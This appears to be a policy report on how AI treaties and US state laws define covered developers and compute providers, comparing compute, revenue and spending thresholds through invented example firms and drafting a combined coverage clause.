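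By 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The convention has worked less well against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators have attributed several later chemical attacks to its armed forces. Any party can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection anywhere on another party's territory, but by 2025 none had done so. Legislation has also been slow. The convention bound the United States in 1997, but the country did not pass its implementing act until 1998, and OPCW inspections of its private plants did not begin until 2000.

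### What the Council of Europe lets each state choose

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. It aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has no compute threshold.

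Article 3 requires each state to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time. The clause was a compromise between governments that wanted to bind companies and others, including the United States, that wanted to concentrate on the public sector.

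If Firm F, the hospital group, is a public body, the convention's duties on transparency, accountability and remedies apply to it in every party state where it operates. If it is private, its duties depend on which option the state chose. The convention's duties apply in full in a state that chose the first option, but a state that chose the second might rely on existing health and consumer law and impose no new duties on Firm F.

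The exemptions matter more for developers. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Firm C, which sells nothing and keeps its model for research, would probably have no obligations under it. This gap is tolerable in a treaty about discrimination by deployed systems, but a treaty meant to prevent the training of dangerous models could not use the same exemption, because it would exclude most of the relevant activity.

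The convention has also been slow to take effect. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and it counted 21 signatories when Albania signed a month later. In September the EU was still the only one to have ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, since the EU is not a member.

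A state that has signed a treaty but not yet decided whether to ratify it owes little. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires only that it not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh considers the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, without having to change their laws at once.

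### Prohibiting an activity by "any entity"

Two research proposals go much further. The stricter is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), possibly for decades. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

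Under the draft, each state promises not to carry out certain training runs or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The draft does not list companies. It prohibits new runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty has a lower ceiling, 10^23, because the weights of many such models are already public and nobody can recall them.

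For the invented firms the result is simple:

| Firm | Run | Limit in the MIRI draft | Times over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3×10^26 | 10^24 | 300 |
| B | 6×10^25 | 10^24 | 60 |
| C | 1.5×10^26 | 10^24 | 150 |
| E | 4×10^25 (fine-tuning an older model) | 10^23 | 400 |

None of them could repeat its run. Firm B's low revenue and Firm A's stake in Firm C don't matter, since the prohibition applies to the run. Firm D, like the owner of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, would have to place its chips under monitoring. Firm F could keep using its product, because the draft allows people to continue running existing models.

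The agreement gives some states more power than others. It is governed by an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Amendments bind every party once the Council agrees on them. Other states may recommend changes, but the Council can ignore them. The members' vetoes are closer to those of the UN Security Council's permanent members than to anything in the IAEA's Board of Governors, the comparison Scher and colleagues make. That board has 35 members and normally decides by majority. A middle-sized state would have to accept rules that the United States and China could tighten without its consent, in return for access to chips and some confidence that the two were not racing each other.

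Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its joining a treaty as one. According to the draft's commentary, Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar side agreement could bring its chip factories under an AI treaty without settling its status.

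### States that stay outside the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips in quantities that could matter. Requests to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders are denied by default. An outside state could still rent computing remotely from data centres in party states, where inspectors would monitor its use, although the commentary suggests ending that access too if necessary. These rules resemble the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention and give states a strong reason to join.

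The draft goes well beyond its precedents. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a party may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The other parties agree in advance not to treat them as aggression. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be the target of Protective Actions afterwards. The withdrawal clause is a response to North Korea's exit from the NPT, which requires only three months' notice and has no such rule about equipment a departing state keeps.

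The promise not to call a strike aggression would bind only the parties, so an outside state that was attacked could still invoke the UN Charter's prohibition on force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and many international lawyers would deny that a training run is one. The trade rules therefore have a much stronger legal basis than the strikes.

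### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a milder treaty in March 2025. It would let developers continue developing a model above a compute threshold as long as the model passed its audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine models during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure the developer paused. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used.

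This proposal also covers companies according to what they train, rather than by name. It has no exemption for an international research institute, whereas several rival proposals would let one joint laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else. It gives far more discretion to national bodies than the MIRI draft does, and those bodies vary by country. Scholefield and colleagues note that China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. A treaty would have to state which of them can order a pause.

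The conditional treaty would let Firm A train a successor to its model if the institute in its home state was satisfied, while the MIRI draft would forbid this whatever the tests showed. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so waiting for test results may mean acting too late. The conditional treaty is more likely to attract governments that still want the benefits of more capable models, but it depends on tests that, as its proposers acknowledge, cannot certify a model as safe.

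### Which states must join before a treaty starts

Both proposals need the United States and China, but neither specifies how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. Drafters would have to either name the states that must join, as the test-ban treaty does, or let the agreement take effect among whichever states join first.

The case for naming the United States and China rests on competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these figures, if either country stayed out, a treaty would achieve little and would penalise its own members. If Firm B's home state joins and stops large training runs while Firm A's stays out, the treaty mainly removes one of Firm A's competitors.

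The argument against naming states whose ratification is required is that each one gets a veto and can demand concessions for lifting it. The chance that all of them ratify also falls quickly as the list grows. If each of 44 states were 95% likely to ratify and they decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95^44, or about 10%. For two states it would be about 90%. Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation is still a good reason to keep any list very short.

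| Treaty | Who must ratify before it starts | Opened for signature | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Still not in force in 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Any five signatories, including three member states | September 2024 | Still not in force in September 2026 |

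The NPT required ratification by three named states and took effect in under two years because all three wanted it. The Council of Europe convention set a very low bar for entry into force, but after two years it had still not taken effect. Portfolio suggests two reasons: approval at home takes more work than a signature, and entry into force would create a conference of the parties that could interpret the text and monitor how governments carry it out. An easy entry rule does not help much if governments prefer that the treaty not take effect.

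Open accession can also come with restrictions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada and Japan among the signatories, but not China, which took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, a state that did not help negotiate it can join only if it is invited with the consent of every existing party. This rule would be a serious flaw in a treaty that needs China's participation.

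Some treaties enter into force once their parties account for a set share of what the treaty regulates, rather than requiring named states to join. The Paris Agreement on climate change required 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, and it entered into force in less than a year. An AI treaty could use a share of the world's AI computing power. But if one state has three-quarters of that power, as some estimates suggest for the United States, any requirement above 25% would give it a veto even though the treaty doesn't name it.

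It may be better to start different duties at different times. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself. It was in force among willing states by 1969, while Argentina joined only in 1994 and Cuba in 2002. In an AI treaty, duties to report training runs and identify cloud customers would burden a state little even if its rivals stayed out, so they could begin after a few ratifications. A ban on large runs would be a much heavier burden and could wait until both the United States and China had joined. The second stage might never come, leaving only a reporting scheme, though the test-ban treaty's sensors suggest that even this would be worth having.

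### State-run and military projects

A definition built around companies leaves out a government that trains its own model. Suppose a defence ministry rents all of Firm D's chips and trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. The ministry is not a company and has no revenue, and Firm D supplied the chips but did not train the model. If "developer" means a company, the run has no developer, although it used more computing than Firm C's run.

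The arms-control treaties differ in how they treat military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the armed forces first of all. It lets a state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing protective equipment, if it declares them. The NPT lets a non-nuclear-weapon state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The Council of Europe's defence exemption is the broadest of these.

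Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would "ideally" cover private and public models, civilian and military, which suggests they expect full coverage to be difficult. They also report the view that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. The state that built a military model would then probably also be the one to judge it, and other parties would have little reason to trust the result.

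The MIRI draft has no military exemption, since the prohibition applies to the state as well as every entity under it. But it allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might think this unfair.

The larger weakness of the MIRI draft is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within twelve hours. The MIRI draft relies instead on the US and Chinese intelligence services, which would receive all the technical body's data and continue to watch each other. That might satisfy the two governments, but a smaller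 party would have to trust what they told it.

The definition is easy to repair. A treaty can define a developer as "any person or body, public or private, including a ministry, armed force or intelligence agency, that trains a model or has one trained for it". Both the defence ministry and a contractor that trained the model for it would then be developers. Governments will resist that wording more than any compute threshold. A drafter who has to give way should at least keep the duty to declare that a military training run above the threshold took place, even if its purpose and results remain secret.

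## Writing a test for developers

A definition that covers everyone who trains a model would include a student with one graphics card, so drafters add a criterion to pick out the developers whose work could do serious harm. Laws and proposals mostly use five criteria: training compute, revenue, spending on research and development (R&D), measured capability and number of users. Three US states now use training compute and revenue, in almost identical words. The EU starts from compute and lets officials also consider capability and number of users.

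### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. The wording appears in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. (Affiliates are, roughly, companies under the same control.)

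The count of operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model receives a reward for good answers. The definition also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, so a company that starts a run planned for 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day.

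Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a short description of each new frontier model it releases. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the stricter duties are for companies with more resources. It also records that late amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

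New York began with a different test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the legislature's first version covered a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. A client alert on JD Supra puts the threshold for those at $5 million of compute.

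A 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no separate rule for distilled models, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. It defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, so it would not cover a defence ministry that trained its own model.

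Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the law starts on the same date as New York's and that many of its duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two states, but that Illinois also requires an independent audit. Under the version the state Senate passed, a company that has just become large has 90 days before the audit duty begins (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

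### Firms A, B and C under each test

The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the American figure. A third approach is to test the company's spending instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer a sample clause that covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI R&D in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the clause as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another figure.

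| Test | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois, lower tier: over 10^26 operations | Yes (3×10^26) | No (6×10^25) | Yes (1.5×10^26) |
| The same laws, upper tier: also over $500 million revenue with affiliates | Yes ($4 billion) | No | Only if Firm A is its affiliate |
| New York's first version: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | Yes | No | Probably |
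| EU presumption: over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes on compute, but it has released nothing |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Yes ($6 billion) | Yes ($1.2 billion) | No ($0.8 billion), unless its spending counts with Firm A's |

Only Firm A meets every test. Firm B has no duties under the three state laws but meets the EU test and the spending test. Firm C's EU entry has a caveat because the firm has not put its model on the EU market.

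The "probably" in the table rests on a rough calculation. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $140 million, and Firm C's would cost about $210 million. New York's first version would therefore have put Firm C under its full set of duties. Under the amended version, Firm C is in the upper tier only if its tie to Firm A is close enough to make them affiliates.

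The lower tier requires very little of Firm C. The firm must report incidents, but a company has to describe a new model only when it releases one. Summaries of risks from internal use would suit a company that keeps its model to itself, but only large frontier developers must provide them. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a real example of this kind of company. It announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By moving from compute cost to revenue, New York made its law simpler and more like California's, but reduced what the law requires of such companies.

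### How each criterion goes wrong

SB 53 lists factors for the California Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the law's definitions. Three would be useful to any drafter: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Training compute does well on the first of these, since a developer can estimate it in advance. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute correlates with performance better than parameter count or dataset size does, and is harder to manipulate. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and its link to capability weakens as algorithms improve.

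OpenAI's o1 model showed another way the link can weaken. Before its release in September 2024, many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and the model did better when it had more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. A count of training operations leaves out the computing a model uses while answering.

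Even the count of training operations is less simple than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include:

- the computing used to generate artificial training data;
- work that a developer repeats after a run fails;
- an experimental technique that adds nothing to the model;
- learning that continues after release.

California's SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, that compute counts. Suppose Firm B uses 5×10^25 operations to generate training text and another 6×10^25 to train its next model on that text. The total is 1.1×10^26 if both count. Firm B could reasonably argue that California's definition leaves it below the state's 10^26 threshold, while a regulator using the EU's counting method would put it above.

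Revenue is much easier to check, at least for companies with audited accounts. It is a rough guide to how many people a company could affect and how much paperwork it can afford, but a poor guide to what its models can do. A revenue test also takes effect late. If Firm B trained a model above 10^26 operations and its revenue tripled from $300 million to $900 million in the same year, it would join the upper tier only the following January. In the three state laws the compute test comes first, so revenue alone cannot bring Firm F under them.

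A test based on R&D spending would have covered Firm B and most companies that are building towards a leading model without selling much yet. The sample clause also includes planned spending, so a company can tell early whether it will be covered. Deciding which spending counts is harder. The clause covers work on models trained on broad data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or above. If Firm B spent $250 million of its $1.2 billion on software that reads X-rays, the remaining $950 million would fall below the threshold. Outsiders can rarely check this, because private companies seldom publish such a breakdown. The same budget also buys more research in some places than in others, so a single dollar threshold in an international agreement would be stricter for a company in California than for one with cheaper engineers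 and electricity.

Measured capability is closer to what an agreement is really about. The AI Act uses it, since the formal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" and compute only creates a presumption. However, test results come only after training, and *Legal Considerations* notes that good tests for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to design. There is also a problem of incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. That would be especially damaging while governments and the public depend on developers for most of what they know about new models. (A test based directly on risk would be better still in principle, and even harder to apply.)

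The number of users measures reach. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission considers, among other things, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as a fault that interrupts thousands of businesses at once, but much less sense for help with biological weapons, where one user may be enough. Firm C has no users, and nobody can reliably count the people who run Firm A's open-weight model on their own machines.

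### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to compute thresholds is that many risks don't belong to any single model, so they think the law should be aimed at the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing theft and sabotage. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous in combination, for instance if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other was trained on restricted biological data. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though each is far below the threshold.

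Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks than drug makers. US law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because drugs take years to develop and a pill already shipped does not usually become riskier when its maker changes a procedure. Many rules for banks depend on the institution's size, because banks' products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a sound product unsafe overnight.

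A test based on the company also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a disclosure rule tied to new models has to specify which changes matter. A rule for companies could require regular reports on any major new capability or dangerous tendency, however the company divides its products. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan put at the frontier.

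One argument for a threshold based on annual AI spending is that it would need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change less quickly than their models. This is probably right about the companies, but it is less convincing about a fixed dollar figure. AI budgets have grown so quickly that $1 billion a year could become ordinary for a mid-sized developer within a few years, and the figure would then need revision too.

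The obvious weakness of rules that cover only the largest companies is that a small company may build something dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such rules would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. On how to regulate the remaining companies, they write that "we do not have any very good answer", though they suggest that society would need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They maintain that special rules for the leading companies would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own.

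That concession weakens their case less than it might seem, because a compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses the same small companies. The threshold does provide an early filter that is fairly easy to apply. If Firm C tells a regulator that it is about to start a run of 1.5×10^26 operations, the regulator can ask about security and testing before the model exists. A spending test gives early notice about the company, but it would have missed Firm C.

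The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible intermediate step, a mixed law under which training one very large model brings the whole company under the rules. SB 53 comes close to this. The framework it requires from large developers has to cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. But these duties still concern frontier models. If Firm A distilled its model into a small one using 2×10^25 operations, it would not have to publish SB 53's report for the small model, however capable that model was.

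How a law combines its criteria matters as much as the thresholds it sets. If it required more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $1 billion of R&D, it would cover only Firm A. If it used *or* instead, it would cover all three firms. Using *or* is better for an agreement about catastrophic risk, because Firms B and C are each serious developers by one measure. However, more companies would have to file reports, including some that turn out to pose little risk.

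### How many models will pass 10^26 operations

A threshold that covers too many models would overwhelm the authority that reads the reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It does not name the analysts or describe their method, though the 2030 figure matches one the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. Going from 30 to 200 in three years means growth of nearly 90% a year.

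*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) gives a forecast with a clearer method. It projects the total computing power that developers will use for training and divides it between large and small runs, using the pattern of earlier years. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. At a steady growth rate, Crowell & Moring's figures imply about 56 models above 10^26 in 2028, near the bottom of the 45–148 range.

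It is hard to tell whether the forecasts are on track, because developers often do not publish their training compute and the current count is therefore an estimate. In mid-2025, for example, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not determine whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 had crossed the threshold. The count of "only a handful" in 2026 does suggest that there has been no sudden increase. The forecasts also assume that developers will keep using most of their additional compute for larger training runs. If they use more of it to run models, the count will grow more slowly even as capabilities improve.

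The burden on a regulator also depends on how many companies train the models. Two hundred models might come from fifteen developers, each with a series of releases, and a regulator could manage fifteen companies. The burden would be heavier if a hundred companies had trained two models each.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a far more stable count. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they may keep secret. Also, if somebody trained a model with 5×10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26 and Firms A, B and C would no longer be covered, although their models would be as dangerous as before.

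### Who may change the test

Any numerical threshold will become outdated, so a law has to specify who can revise it. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The September 2025 amendments, which the committee analysis attributes to opposition concerns, removed that power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, and only the legislature can adopt them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the Department collected public comments for it until the end of May 2026.

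The Department may recommend new numbers and new criteria, including criteria based on capability. It must take account of international standards and align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. But the legislature can ignore the report. This protects companies from a sudden change by one official, but it also means a threshold may stay in place long after the experts have advised against it.

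| Law | Who reviews the test | First review | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | By January 2027 | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (as the Senate passed it) | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General | By January 2029 | Legislature |
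| EU AI Act | European Commission | No fixed date for the compute figure | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

New York's office can also make rules to implement its act. It probably could not use them to replace 10^26 with another figure, because a regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition. The three states have similar tests today, but three bodies will advise them in three different years, so their thresholds could diverge.

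Delegating the decision to an agency is faster, but can still be slow. *Legal Considerations* reports that a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. A court may then reject the rule. US courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, for example, a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", over the industry's objection. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but would be wise to do so explicitly.

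It would also be wise to let the agency change the type of measure. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers according to how many millions of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. SB 1047 risked the same problem, since it would have let an agency revise the number of operations but not replace compute with another measure. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers allow for changes to both the number and the measure.

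### Designation, appeal and removal in the EU

A company can try to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The procedure is in Article 52 of the AI Act. For Firm B, assuming it offers its model in Europe, it works like this:

1. Firm B must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes 10^25 operations or after it learns that the model will.
2. With the notification it may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used.
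3. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, it rejects it and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it could cover a small distilled model that turned out to be unusually capable. The three American states would have to pass a new law to do that.

Starting six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, usually within about two months. Its duties continue during the challenge unless the court suspends them.

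The American laws have no comparable route out of the lower tier. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, so Firm C would still be one in 2040, even if larger models had become common, unless the legislature changed the definition. A large developer leaves the upper tier automatically when its revenue falls to $500 million or less. A developer can also leave under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, because it counts only last year's and this year's spending.

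*Legal Considerations* discusses a different exit, in which a model leaves the frontier category once regulators understand it well enough. US chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official list as new and subjects it to extra control. This approach suits the purpose of learning about unfamiliar systems. But a familiar model can still be dangerous, so leaving the category shouldn't end every duty.

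### A combined clause

The clause below covers a developer that meets either of two criteria, and allows designation of developers that meet neither. "Authority" means whichever body administers the agreement.

> 1. A Developer is covered if (a) in the past five years it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training and the generation of artificial data; or (b) it spent more than $1 billion on AI R&D in the last calendar year or plans to do so in this one.
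> 2. The Authority may designate any other Developer whose model has dangerous capabilities similar to those of a model covered under paragraph 1. It must first give its reasons and allow 30 days for a reply.
> 3. A designated Developer may appeal to an independent tribunal within 60 days. Its duties apply during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends them.
> 4. The Authority must review each designation every year and end it if the reasons no longer hold.
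> 5. The Authority may change the figures in paragraph 1 once a year, with six months' notice. It may propose a different criterion, which takes effect if two-thirds of the parties approve.

Firm A meets both criteria in paragraph 1. Firm B qualifies through its spending, and Firm C qualifies through its training run. Neither revenue nor the link between Firms A and C affects whether the firms are covered. Each firm's contribution to the Authority's costs could still depend on its revenue.

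Paragraph 2 is for a company that spends $200 million a year and uses 2×10^25 operations to train a model that is unusually good at designing viruses. The Authority would learn about such a company only after somebody had tested the model, so designation cannot replace the early warning that compute provides. The five-year limit in paragraph 1 is a guess. If it is too short, a company could stop training, keep a dangerous model in use and wait for its duties to expire. The Authority would then have to designate the company.

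## Covering compute providers

Even a developer that doesn't disclose a training run has to get computing power for it. If an agreement also binds the companies that supply this power, the authority gains a second source of information and sometimes a way to stop the run. But "compute provider" can mean several kinds of business, and most of them know little about what runs on the chips.

### From the chip designer to the reseller

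A chip designer such as Nvidia sells the hardware. The chips' owner may be a company that never operates them, like the financing vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic. A data-centre landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling for other companies' machines. A cloud seller operates machines and rents them out over the internet. A reseller rents capacity from a cloud seller and sells it on. Firm D owns its chips and rents them out itself, so it is both an owner and a cloud seller.

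| Business | What it can normally see | Duties it could carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | Who bought the chips and how many, but often not who rents them afterwards | Report large sales; refuse some buyers |
| Owner that leases out chips | The company leasing them and the terms | Report leases and resales |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant and the electricity bill | Declare the site and its power capacity; admit inspectors |
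| Cloud seller | The account holder, the chips and hours used, power use and network traffic, but not code or data | Identify customers; keep records; report large runs; cut off access |
| Reseller | Its own customers and their bills | Identify its customers and tell the cloud seller who they are |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud sellers already record, drawing partly on six interviews with them. A customer can fake a name or address but can hardly alter the billing record, which gives the number of chips and the hours of use. A large training run is also recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and constantly exchange data with one another, but very little with the outside internet. A cloud seller can therefore probably tell training from the everyday running of a finished model, and estimate how many operations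 the training took.

In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software that classified computing jobs from such data was right 95% of the time, which may not be accurate enough. If a cloud seller handled 1,000 large jobs a year and only ten were reportable, software with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 50 others. Researchers had also run most of the test jobs themselves, on fairly standard software, and jobs from a customer with something to hide would be harder to classify.

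Cloud providers cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they cannot confirm which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a safety test. Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this at scale. Until someone does, an agreement should leave duties about training data and safety tests with the developer.

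When a customer buys computing power through a reseller, an agreement has to bind both the reseller and the cloud provider, because neither has all the information. The cloud provider has the technical records but sees only the reseller's account, while the reseller knows the customer but may not see the machines.

A chip designer's main power is to refuse future orders. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. This policy is separate from the White House Accord, where Nvidia's signature covered only its own models. The policy works only if buyers are honest about who rents their chips, and it matters less as developers find other suppliers. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading developers has fallen to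 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. A duty on chip designers would have to bind Nvidia's competitors too, including Google.

### The MIRI draft's covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft regulates hardware instead of sorting businesses into roles. The version on the website for If Anyone Builds It, the book behind the proposal, defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would form a covered cluster.

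Because the definition includes chips that are in the same place even if they aren't connected, an owner cannot escape it by disconnecting them. But it is unclear how the definition applies when ten small companies each keep ten H100s in the same landlord's building. Read literally, it treats the 100 chips as one cluster with no single owner, so a drafter should specify whether the duty falls on the landlord or whether each owner's chips are counted separately.

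The draft sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations a second:

- 16 × 990 trillion = 15,840 trillion operations a second at peak.
- At 40% utilisation, that leaves about 6,340 trillion.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 2×10^23 operations a year.

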